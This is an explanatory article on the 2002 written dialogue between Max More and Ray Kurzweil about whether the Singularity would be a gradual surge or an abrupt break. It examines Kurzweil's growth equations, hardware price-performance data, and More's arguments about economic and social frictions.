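# Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity (2002): gradual surge or abrupt break?

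## What did More and Kurzweil mean by a surge, and how far apart were they?

*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* is a written dialogue about the pace of the technological Singularity, a historically brief period in which technology, above all intelligence greater than human, transforms human life. The website KurzweilAI.net published the dialogue on 26 February 2002. Writers disagree about whether the change would be sudden. More expected a "surge", his word for change that is very fast by historical standards but continuous, uneven and never infinite. Kurzweil accepted the word and applied it to his own forecast.

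Max More, born in Bristol in 1964, is a philosopher who founded the Extropy Institute, a nonprofit devoted to the future of humanity. He developed extropianism, a form of transhumanism, which holds that people can use science and technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. His exchange with Kurzweil appears on his website as a "high-profile debate".

Ray Kurzweil is an inventor who worked on software that reads printed text, recognises speech and synthesises music. He described this work in June 2002 in an online discussion with the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*. The biography published with Kurzweil's *The Singularity* lists the 1999 National Medal of Technology and two books on machine intelligence. In 2002 he was writing a third, *The Singularity Is Near*.

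The dialogue begins with Kurzweil interviewing More about how he came to the subject, what the Singularity is, and whether and when it will happen. Kurzweil then responds at length, with equations and extracts from an email exchange with the roboticist Hans Moravec. More raises objections, Kurzweil replies, and the two part on good terms.

### Vinge's Singularity

Both men were responding to Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought this could happen in four ways. Computers might "wake up" as superhuman minds, or large networks might wake up together with their users. Links between people and computers might become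 so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out solutions in their heads, while natural selection has to try them out in the world. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, including the creation of still more intelligent minds at shorter and shorter intervals. Vinge quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. For ordinary humans, all the old rules would stop applying, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Vinge reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

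### More's three definitions

More thought that Vinge's usage left room for several readings, so he gave Kurzweil three definitions.

The first is the prediction horizon, or "wall", the point beyond which people can't predict anything useful. Some writers fix it at a date, such as 2035, when they expect AI and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the atomic scale) to be in full force. More noted that the horizon need not have a fixed date. As progress accelerates, people can see fewer years ahead, but the horizon also moves forward as they advance. One argument for a fixed date is that superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the best human minds) would break all the rules in an instant.

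More called his second definition the AI-Singularity and associated it with Moravec. In this scenario, superintelligence follows immediately from human-level AI, and the machines rapidly outpace people, who have no guaranteed place in the future. In the happier versions, the machines raise humans to their own level by uploading their minds to computers.

More accepted the third definition, the Singularity as a surge. In this version, progress keeps accelerating, perhaps more slowly than some projections suggest, and carries people rapidly but without a break into a posthuman condition. By "posthuman" More meant no longer bound by human ageing, intelligence and biology. He still called this a Singularity because the transition would be very short by historical standards and life afterwards would be largely or wholly incomprehensible to people as they are now.

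More preferred the idea of a surge because he saw progress in many fields at once, including computing, materials science, neuroscience and biotechnology, and did not expect everything to depend on one machine. He granted that a single runaway AI might bring superintelligence, but thought it more likely to come from networks of computers and their users, or from closer links between people and machines, with some help from biology. Such a surge can reach some people before others, and one person can become posthuman in stages. More thought it fairly likely that very long life would come before superintelligence.

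The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) later made a similar division, separating three schools of thought about the Singularity. The reference page on the forum LessWrong calls them accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). Yudkowsky's main point was that the strong versions contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction that the event-horizon school rules out. More had avoided that conflict by pairing his surge only with the moving horizon, since a continuous change has no date on which everybody loses foresight.

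### How More's use of "surge" changed

In a 1998 critique of Vinge, four years before the dialogue, More rejected the Singularity and wrote that he expected a surge instead. He disputed the belief that superintelligence would follow human-level AI almost automatically and then change everything within hours, days or weeks. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. Even if a superintelligence did appear suddenly, he argued, its effects would be continuous because it would have to work with slower people, companies and machines.

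By 2002 he was calling much the same expectation a Singularity, mainly because he had loosened his definition of the term. He no longer required a nearly vertical curve, as he had in 1998, but only a historically brief transition to a condition that present-day humans could hardly understand.

More returned to the contrast between surge and Singularity in *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009). He complained that the success of Kurzweil's vision had narrowed discussion to arguments for and against it. He instead offered ten scenarios, made up of five levels of change, each in a voluntary and an authoritarian form. The first three levels are regression, a stationary state and steady linear progress. The fourth is the surge, which is exponential progress under constraints, in which technology sometimes slows before it speeds up again. The fifth is the Singularity, which includes any scenario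 where superintelligence arrives discontinuously or where progress is double-exponential, meaning that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil had forecast double-exponential progress in the 2002 dialogue, so the curve he called a surge counts as a Singularity under More's 2009 scheme.

More went further in remarks that the blog 33rd Square reproduced second-hand in *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012). He found the Singularity "a little bit too 'singular'" because it seemed to assume that all technologies would take off together at the same pace. He thought a surge that trails off, or perhaps a series of them, was more likely. This was a substantive change from 2002, when he had expected events to converge on Kurzweil's curves as the Singularity drew near, because a surge that trails off might stop well short of a posthuman condition.

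More returned to the subject in 2025 in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. A reader's comment on the August essay quotes More asking whether to expect "an IE" once machines reach general or superhuman intelligence, and whether people can "maintain AC but avoid IE and a PH". The letters probably stand for intelligence explosion, accelerating change and prediction horizon. On that reading, More now treats the three as separable, which fits his remark in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024) that the Singularity is "really several concepts". A writer on the blog Turing Church reports that More has also become more cautious about the near term, and that he expects the adoption of technology to follow a slow S-curve, which climbs and then levels off.

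### The dates

In 2002, More was reluctant to name a date for the posthuman Singularity. When Kurzweil pressed him, he placed it no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He expected computers as powerful as the human brain by about 2030, but he was not convinced that superhuman intelligence would follow immediately.

After Kurzweil's first reply, the two seemed far apart. Kurzweil called it conservative to expect that by 2029 scientists would have reverse-engineered the brain, understanding it well enough to recreate its powers in a machine. More took this to imply a posthuman transition by 2030, and remarked that he was now "the ultra-conservative". He said the difference mattered in practice, because someone who expects 25 more years of human life as we know it has less reason to save for old age than someone who expects 50.

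Kurzweil then separated two events that More had treated as one. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge holding a typed conversation with it could not tell it from a person. He had just made a public bet on that date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He put the Singularity itself at about 2045, because nanotechnology, biotechnology and the other technologies involved would need longer to mature. That was about five years from More's guess of mid-century.

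The figure understates how far apart they were. Kurzweil was comparing his single estimate with More's best guess within an eighty-year range, and More had said that obstacles he could not model might delay the transition by two years or by twenty. They also described what would come after the transition differently. Kurzweil preferred "post biological" to "post human", since the new intelligence would derive from human designs and from study of the human brain, and he hoped it would keep human values.

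Yudkowsky, who was in the audience for Vinge and Kurzweil's June chat, was puzzled by the interval between Kurzweil's two dates and asked about it. Kurzweil answered that a machine able to pass the test would not transform history by itself. Many more such machines would have to follow, develop into true superintelligences and combine with nanotechnology. Yet he also said that a machine which matched human intelligence would necessarily soar past it. So he accepted the quick step from human-level AI to superintelligence in More's AI-Singularity, but not the instant transformation of the world that More's term also included.

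### Kurzweil's surge

Kurzweil explicitly accepted the surge. He wrote that his laws of technological evolution implied "at least" a surge in the first half of the century, and he called this the conservative view of the Singularity. An exponential curve starts slowly and then climbs steeply, but it stays finite at every date, though the growth may look infinite to someone who cannot keep up with it. But he added that rather small changes to the assumptions in his equations would make the growth truly infinite.

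He also explained the wall, arguing that a change nobody could follow today might be clear enough when it came, because people would by then have enhanced their own minds, and at any moment someone, perhaps a superintelligence, would understand what was happening. In June he compared this to a black hole, whose edge looks different from inside and from outside. Vinge agreed and cited Moravec's view that people whose intellect keeps improving see no singularity, while those who keep a merely human intellect may find the transition unknowable.

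Kurzweil, however, mistakenly took the "wall" to imply infinite change, as in a mathematical singularity. More's prediction horizon requires only change too fast or too strange for human minds to foresee. Vinge also denied, in a statement that More reprinted in 2024, that his term implied any quantity growing without limit. He compared humans after the Singularity to a goldfish, to which nobody could explain the modern world. A finite surge can therefore still end at a wall beyond which unenhanced humans cannot foresee events.

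### Friction, inevitability and salvation

More and Kurzweil largely agreed on the curve itself but differed over friction, meaning anything outside the technology that delays its use or effects, such as old business processes, habits, law or distrust. More thought Kurzweil's curve might describe the invention of new technologies very well but their effects much less well, because the slower parts of society hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil agreed that the parts move at different speeds but denied that the slow ones matter much. He pointed out that people who still plough with oxen have not slowed down the designers of microprocessors.

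They also differed over whether progress is inevitable. More called a posthuman future highly likely, but thought it would take hard work, some wisdom and some luck, and that biological warfare or a cultural revolt against change could prevent it. Kurzweil replied that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends, and that halting progress was "essentially impossible". More then clarified that he also thought a general halt unlikely. He was concerned about local and temporary halts, which can kill people, as when a woman dies in childbirth because her culture refuses her medical care, or a patient dies because religious conservatives have held up stem-cell research. Kurzweil strongly agreed. Four months later, asked about nuclear war, he allowed that a total disaster could stop the process, though he thought this unlikely. So they differed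 in how confident they were, but by less than the word "inevitable" suggests.

More saw a moral danger in the word "Singularity". He warned that people everywhere attach themselves to beliefs that promise salvation, and that the Singularity could become another, a "Future Rapture" in which technology replaces God. He thought the risk was greatest when people expect it at a specific moment and as the certain result of other people's work. He called people who wait for it this way "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew of advocates of very long life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, and who trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. The only benefit he could see in this attitude was that it might displace even more unreasonable beliefs.

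Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity, because technology can go badly wrong and someone has to watch it. But he suggested that the longing for salvation need not be irrational: "Perhaps we have this inclination precisely to anticipate the Singularity." That would mean religion had hijacked the Singularity, not the other way around.

More objected that this sounded teleological, as if someone had deliberately given humans this longing, when nobody designed humans. He traced it instead to people's desire to understand and solve problems. When they feel helpless, they hope for a higher power that can do it for them, whether a god, a government or a car mechanic. He considered the hope irrational only when people take unfounded stories as literal fact.

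Kurzweil conceded that humans evolved and had no designer, but answered that a yearning for transcendence is a useful survival tool for a species that can model and extend its own abilities. This is a valid form of evolutionary explanation, since a trait can spread because it helped our ancestors, but it explains only a general drive to exceed limits. Natural selection cannot favour a trait for the sake of an event that has not yet happened, so the claim that the longing exists to anticipate the Singularity is still unsupported.

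## Does Kurzweil's mathematics give a surge or an infinite spike?

Kurzweil based his forecast on accelerating returns, his thesis that each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress grows at least exponentially. In the dialogue he turned this thesis into equations for computing power, in which growth stays finite at every date only because of one assumption about spending.

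### The model

The model starts with two quantities. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is "world knowledge", meaning what people know about designing and building computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, because people who know more build better computers. He also assumed that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help people learn faster:

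V = c₁W  and  dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current amount, so it grows exponentially as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. Knowledge and computing power both double at fixed intervals.

Kurzweil thought the historical record was steeper than that. By his count, computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002. To make the doubling time shrink, he added a third quantity, N, the money spent on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially by itself: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computation in use, which is N times V:

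dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing by W and integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This has an exponential inside an exponential, so it is a true double exponential.

More and Kurzweil's dialogue uses a different formula, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Kurzweil called it a double exponential, but raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so it reduces to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential in t squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, while a double exponential's growth rate rises by the same percentage. Kurzweil gave the correct form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), a survey by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, repeats the error by giving exp(Ct²) as the double-exponential solution. The error does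 not affect whether growth becomes infinite, because both curves are finite at every date.

### Moravec's objection

Moravec thought Kurzweil was too pessimistic in making computer power proportional to knowledge. In a February 1999 email, he argued that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. One discovery might halve the computation a task needs, another might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a third might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make the computer eight times as effective. Computer power would then grow exponentially with the number of innovations, so that V = exp(W).

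The result depends on whether people or computers produce the knowledge. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first considered a constant number of people working unaided at a steady pace. Knowledge then grows linearly and computer power grows exponentially, as in an ordinary Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, dW/dt = exp(W). The solution is W = log(−1/t) for knowledge and V = −1/t for computer power, where t rises towards zero. Computer power is 1 one unit of time before t = 0, 1,000 a thousandth of a unit before, and infinite at t = 0. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date is called a finite-time singularity.

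The two men agreed that V = exp(W) was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a larger store takes more computation. They also agreed that Kurzweil's original assumption was too pessimistic, so they looked for the weakest assumption that still produced infinity. Moravec found that V = exp(√W) was enough, and Kurzweil found that a small change to his own model was too. If spending on computation grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as W². Adding a constant for human work gives dW/dt = W² + 1. The solution, W = tan(t), reaches infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

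Kurzweil's mathematics therefore gives a surge only if spending on computers is independent of knowledge. Sandberg saw no clear reason to assume this, because growing knowledge should also enlarge the economy that pays for the computers. If spending rises with any positive power of knowledge, the double exponential becomes a finite-time singularity.

### The threshold for infinity

The general rule is simple. Suppose that dW/dt = W^p and that W starts at 1. If p is exactly 1, W grows exponentially and never reaches infinity. If p is above 1, the solution is

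W = [1 − (p − 1)t]^(−1/(p − 1))

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(p − 1). That is t = 1 for p = 2, t = 10 for p = 1.1 and t = 100 for p = 1.01.

In his emails, Moravec had placed the threshold for an infinite spike somewhere between W and W². In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that any exponent even slightly above 1 is enough. He then multiplied W by logarithms to examine growth laws that are faster than W but slower than W raised to any exponent above 1.

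| Growth law (W = 1 at t = 0) | Solution | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| dW/dt = W | e^t | never |
| dW/dt = W(1 + ln W) | exp(e^t − 1) | never |
| dW/dt = W^1.1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | at t = 10 |
| dW/dt = W(1 + (ln W)²) | exp(tan t) | at t ≈ 1.57 |
| dW/dt = W(1 + ln W)² | exp(t/(1 − t)) | at t = 1 |
| dW/dt = W² | 1/(1 − t) | at t = 1 |

A single logarithm gives a double exponential, which is finite, and squaring the logarithm brings infinity back.

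Kurzweil acknowledged in his 2005 appendix that any power above 1 leads to a singularity, but he chose the single logarithm, arguing for a growth rate of W + W ln W by analogy with networks. When the Internet doubles in size, he wrote, its value to each user less than doubles, rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of users. The value of the whole network is then n log n, rather than the n² that Ethernet inventor Bob Metcalfe had proposed. This argument is weak because a network's value to its users is different from the rate at which knowledge produces more knowledge. Kurzweil also argued that the data matched a double exponential, and that infinite knowledge was hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite.

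He had given much the same reason in the dialogue. He found the infinite case hard to imagine, so he assumed that the formulas "stop just short" of it, and he concluded that "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions" separates the wall from the surge. The difference is mathematically subtle, because exponents of 1 and 1.01 give nearly the same curve for a long time, and no historical record of computing is precise enough to tell them apart.

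A surge and an infinite spike differ less in practice than in mathematics. Sandberg compared these singularities with those in theories of gravity, which mark the point where the theory stops applying. A growth model can describe the present well and still fail near the date when it predicts an infinite value, because factors outside the model become more important. For example, several researchers fitted world population to a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. The curve matched the record well until about 1970, when actual growth fell below it. If Moravec's equations were right, people should expect growth to keep speeding up until some limit stopped it.

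Such a model can still imply very fast change before any limit applies. Sandberg describes one that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. It starts when machines come close to human ability. Money spent on AI enlarges the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, and the larger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper. If computing per dollar doubles every four years at the start, the model reaches infinity in under five years. With a hundredth of the spending, it takes between 21 and 22 years.

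### Kurzweil's reply to Kelly

In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised Kurzweil's graphs in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay for his online book The Technium. Kelly argued that exponential growth always seems to shoot up to infinity "just about now", no matter when one looks.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and he called infinity irrelevant. He now said that "singularity" referred to the event horizon, or edge, of a black hole, where density is large but finite. He thus dropped his 2002 reading of the wall as infinite change. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he repeated that rates of change will not become infinite.

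On this account, the effect of growth depends on how large the growing quantity already is. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network doubled from 10 million nodes, and this affected society far more, although the curve looked identical. This is a good answer to Kelly, but it undermines a favourite phrase of Kurzweil's, the "knee of the curve", where slow growth supposedly turns explosive. An exponential has no knee, and where one seems to appear depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil still said that humanity was "at the knee of the curve" in a March 2025 talk, reproduced in the collection of transcripts *Ray Kurzweil* (2025).

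### The fitted curve against real hardware

Kurzweil fitted a curve to the price-performance of twentieth-century computers, the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys. In calculations per second per $1,000, it is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a true double exponential, unlike the general formula in the dialogue. It gives about 8×10⁹ for 2002, 1.1×10¹⁶ for 2023 and 1.1×10¹⁷ for 2026. More's doubts were about the effects of inventions, so both men expected the forecast to do best on hardware.

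Kurzweil's equations can explain the shape of his curve but not its numbers, so the curve follows from them less closely than he implied. In the equations, the growth rate of computer power rises in proportion to spending on computation. On the curve, that rate rises by only about 1.2 per cent a year, or 3.4-fold in a century. If the equations held, spending would have grown just as slowly. Kurzweil put this spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2002, which would imply nearly $300 billion in 1900, before electronic computers existed.

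The research organisation Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of the AI chips that companies bought each quarter by what they paid, in constant 2025 dollars. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4×10¹² bit-operations per second. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so dividing by 16 or 8 gives ordinary operations at 16-bit or 8-bit precision.

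| Hardware | Operations per second per $1,000 | Year when Kurzweil's curve reached that level |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, late 2025, 16-bit (Epoch AI) | 9×10¹³ | 2016 |
| Average AI chip, late 2025, 8-bit (Epoch AI) | 1.8×10¹⁴ | 2017 |
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit (Epoch AI) | 4.5×10¹⁴ | 2018 |

At the end of 2025 the curve stood at about 10¹⁷. The average chip was therefore below it by a factor of about 600 at 8-bit precision and nearly 1,200 at 16-bit, or eight to nine years behind schedule. Google's chip was about seven years behind, though Epoch AI prices it at Google's own cost, which is lower than an outside buyer would pay. Kurzweil did not say which year's dollars he used, but if he meant 2002 dollars, each of which bought about 1.8 times as much as a 2025 dollar, the gap shrinks by about a year. But Epoch AI uses peak speeds and leaves out the rest of the computer, so a complete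 computer would fall further short.

Kurzweil's recent figures also fall below the curve. *The Singularity is Nearer* reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. His 2002 curve implies a 220,000-fold gain between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times as much. In the Science Friday radio interview *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that a constant dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion now, and called this a 75-quadrillion-fold increase. Those two figures give an increase of only about 19 quadrillion. A 75-quadrillion-fold gain would need about half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5×10¹⁴ per $1,000, which is still a twentieth of what the curve gives for 2023. He did not state the numerical precision of these calculations.

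### Has growth kept speeding up?

A double exponential requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. On Kurzweil's curve it falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2002 and just under 0.9 years in 2025. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range of 36 to 66 per cent a year is well below the roughly 118 per cent the curve requires. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, after which price-performance roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years with one big change of chips are too few to establish a long-term trend.

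A longer record shows no sign of the required acceleration either. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8 per cent a year for 16-bit operations and 31.3 per cent for 32-bit, doubling about every 2 and 2.5 years respectively. The raw 16-bit speed of each year's best chips grew by 68.7 per cent a year, slightly slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. The newer gains also came with higher prices and greater power use. Some of the headline progress in AI chips comes from reducing the bits used for each number from 16 to 4, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that this can continue.

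Kurzweil no longer describes the trend as a double exponential. He told Science Friday that it was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is how a plain exponential looks; a double exponential would bend upwards. His figures fit the plain exponential better. A 75-quadrillion-fold gain between 1939 and 2023 means one doubling every 1.5 years on average, and an 11,200-fold gain since 2005 means one every 1.3 years. That slight acceleration is much less than his double-exponential curve requires.

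Because real growth is slower than the curve, the delay gets longer. In Epoch AI's data at 8-bit precision, the delay grew from about seven years in early 2023 to eight and a half at the end of 2025. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. If the doubling time stays at 1.7 years, that will happen around 2037, when he expected the same computing power to cost one cent.

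He also published a slower forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicts in the main text of his 2005 book that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, while the curve in the book's appendix reaches that level around the start of 2026. Even the slower forecast looks too fast, because at Epoch AI's rate, 8-bit hardware would get there in about 2041.

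### What the brain estimate means

To estimate the brain's capacity, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second. He considered this conservatively high. His 2005 appendix uses 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10¹⁹ for one that also reproduces the important details of every neuron and connection. He told Kelly that estimates based on working models of brain regions ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. In 2024 he told Science Friday that about a trillion calculations per second would match what humans can do. He was discussing a chart of calculations per dollar, so he may have meant a trillion per dollar, or 10¹⁵ for $1,000.

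Kurzweil argued that such differences hardly matter, because an estimate that is wrong by orders of magnitude moves the date by only a few years. His argument depends on the double exponential. On his curve, going from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ takes between eight and nine years, but with a fixed doubling time of 1.7 years it takes about seventeen.

A computer that performs as many basic operations per second as Kurzweil attributes to a brain still needs software to organise them into thought. Kurzweil told Kelly that his estimate covered only the hardware, and in *The Singularity* he called the software the more controversial part. He expected study of the brain to supply it. The operation count also leaves out how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of this transfer doubled every 3.4 years, while the speed of 16-bit computation doubled every 1.4 years,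 so fast processors can spend much of their time waiting for data.

This much computation becomes possible before its price falls to Kurzweil's $1,000 target. At late-2025 prices, 2×10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second required about $115,000 of average AI chips, which many companies and universities can afford. The delay in Kurzweil's price forecast therefore does not mean that human-level AI has to wait until the late 2030s.

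## Do economic and social frictions slow the change, as More argued?

More doubted that the world would change as quickly as computers improved. He first gave his reasons in his 1998 critique of Vinge, where he considered what a superintelligence would have to do after it appeared.

More argued that a superintelligent machine would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Building anything it designed would take time unless advanced robots and nanotechnology already existed. More expected the machine to join the economy and speed it up slightly, while working mostly at the pace of the slower organisations around it.

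More thought the effect would depend on how many superintelligences were at work and how far they outperformed people, and that one or a few would make little difference to overall growth. The claim about one or a few is the weakest part of his argument, because the owner of one such program could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. A lot of valuable work, such as writing software, also happens entirely on computers. More's case is stronger for work that needs a factory, a clinical trial or a change in the law.

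### Slow organisations

By 2002 More could also draw on his work helping businesses deal with change. He had repeatedly seen them struggle to use powerful new software. Projects to install customer relationship management software, which tracks a company's dealings with its customers, were notorious for failing. The software itself usually worked, and More blamed the failures on poor planning and on managers who didn't change business processes or employees' incentives.

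Kurzweil agreed that many organisations can't master change, but answered that "ultimately such organizations will not be the ones to thrive". Competition does remove slow companies, but this can take years and requires a faster rival, which a court or a public school system may not have. Kurzweil explained why friction might eventually end, but More was concerned with how long that would take.

More could not say how long economic and social frictions would delay the change, but guessed between two and twenty years. He expected the frictions to weaken near the end, once people understood emotions and social processes well enough to change them. Kurzweil's equations might therefore overstate early progress and understate progress in the last stages, when practice catches up with technology. If change starts out behind Kurzweil's curve but still meets it near the Singularity, it must at some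 point go faster than the curve, so More's surge would end more steeply than Kurzweil's. More's view is also hard to test, because slow change today is compatible with both a long delay and a rapid catch-up later.

### How fast people adopt new technology

More pointed out that steel mills, electricity, the telephone and the Internet all took decades to have widespread effects after their introduction. He granted that the Web suggested this delay was shrinking, but offered fuel cells, which turn fuel directly into electricity, as a counterexample. Engineers had known about them for decades, but they seemed ready to make a major contribution only in 2002. Kurzweil agreed that their use was about to grow rapidly. Both men were too optimistic, because fuel cells still supply only a tiny share of the world's energy.

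Kurzweil's main reply was that adoption speeds up along with everything else. The dialogue included Kurzweil's chart of the time between a technology's invention and its use by a quarter of the US population. He conceded that technologies not based on information improve more slowly, but he thought their growth was exponential too.

The result of any such comparison depends on which event counts as the invention. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, is an example. If a quarter of Americans were using it by the end of 2024, adoption took two years from OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It took seven years from 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, and more than 65 years from the perceptron, an early neural network of the late 1950s.

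A fair chart would start counting from the same kind of event for every technology, such as the first working device or the first product on sale. Counting from the telephone's invention but from a finished consumer product for AI would exaggerate the acceleration. Even with consistent dates, chatbots probably spread much faster than telephones did. A telephone company had to run wires to each home, but most people already had a device and an Internet connection they could use for a chatbot. This fits Kurzweil's thesis of accelerating returns.

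But adoption is a poor measure of effect. A person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user, and so does a programmer who works with one all day.

### The delay in productivity

More's best example was the computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, he wrote, yet the effect on productivity (output per hour worked) and economic growth became evident only in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised to make better use of them. Kurzweil did not respond to this example, and his adoption chart doesn't refute it, because these companies had adopted computers long before they benefited much from them.

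A reader commenting on More's August 2025 essay gave figures for US productivity since 1950, which the table shows as yearly rates. The last row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which covers US businesses outside farming.

| Period | Total growth in productivity | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1985 | 110% | 2.1% |
| 1985–2020 | 79% | 1.7% |
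| 1990–2005 | 39% | 2.2% |
| 2005–2020 | 21% | 1.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The reader argued that technological change is not accelerating, because in any two consecutive periods of equal length since 1950, productivity grew faster in the earlier one. This is inconsistent with the figures, which together imply that productivity grew by only about 6 per cent between 1985 and 1990. If growth had slowed in each later five-year period, productivity could have grown by at most 21 per cent between 1990 and 2005, but it grew by 39 per cent. The claim fails because of the 1990s improvement that More had attributed to computers.

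That improvement ended after 2005, when growth fell to 1.3 per cent a year. Computers therefore brought a temporary boost after a long delay, which resembles the surge that trails off in More's later remarks. The person who replied to the reader, apparently More, accepted that economic growth shows no trend towards acceleration and added that AI might change this, "but so far we have seen no sign".

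The latest figures are better, though not exceptional. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports official data showing that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent between July and September. Growth over the year to September was 2.1 per cent, so the previous three quarters must have averaged about 1.6 per cent. In manufacturing, the third-quarter rate was only 0.3 per cent. The year's growth was well above the average for 2005 to 2020, but about the same as that for 1990 to 2005. The official release did not explain the rise, and productivity varies enough from year to year that AI need not be the cause.

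Four years after ChatGPT appeared, AI has not pushed US productivity growth outside its historical range. The frictions More described would explain this, but so would the short time businesses have had to use the technology. Computers took decades to show an effect on productivity. If Kurzweil is right that delays are shrinking, AI should take much less time.

### When the slowest step sets the pace

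More claimed that the slow parts of society hold back the fast ones, and Kurzweil denied it. Who is right depends on whether the slow and fast parts belong to the same process.

Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a product. AI makes 80 days of this work ten times faster and leaves the other 20 days unchanged. The 80 days shrink to 8, so development takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other work would still take 20 days, so the company could develop products at most five times faster.

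In general, if a share p of a process becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Each further doubling of speed in the fast part saves less time. In the example, the unchanged work now takes 20 of the 28 days, so doubling the AI's speed again saves only four days.

The calculation supports More when a process can't finish without the slow steps. A drug company might use AI to find a promising molecule in a day, but it still has to give the drug to patients and wait to see whether they recover. It can run many trials at once and so produce more drugs, but each drug takes as long as before to reach the market.

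The people in Kurzweil's example who plough with oxen don't affect the calculation because they play no part in designing Intel's microprocessors. The example shows that a technology can advance quickly while much of the world doesn't use it. But it doesn't cover slow steps inside Intel or among the customers who have to find uses for its chips.

Kurzweil would do better to reply that technology can take over the slow steps too. If computer simulation replaced 10 of the 20 unchanged days, the greatest possible speed-up would rise from fivefold to tenfold. The dispute would then be about how much of the slow work machines can replace, and how soon, since simulation can replace some experiments but not voters' consent to a new law.

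More also cited programming as a slow part, since languages and tools seemed to him to improve only slowly. Kurzweil, who had written software for forty years, replied that teams of three or four people at his companies achieved in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. These estimates support More, because over twelve years processors would improve about 4,000-fold and software productivity only fourfold. Any project that needed both would increasingly have to wait for the programmers.

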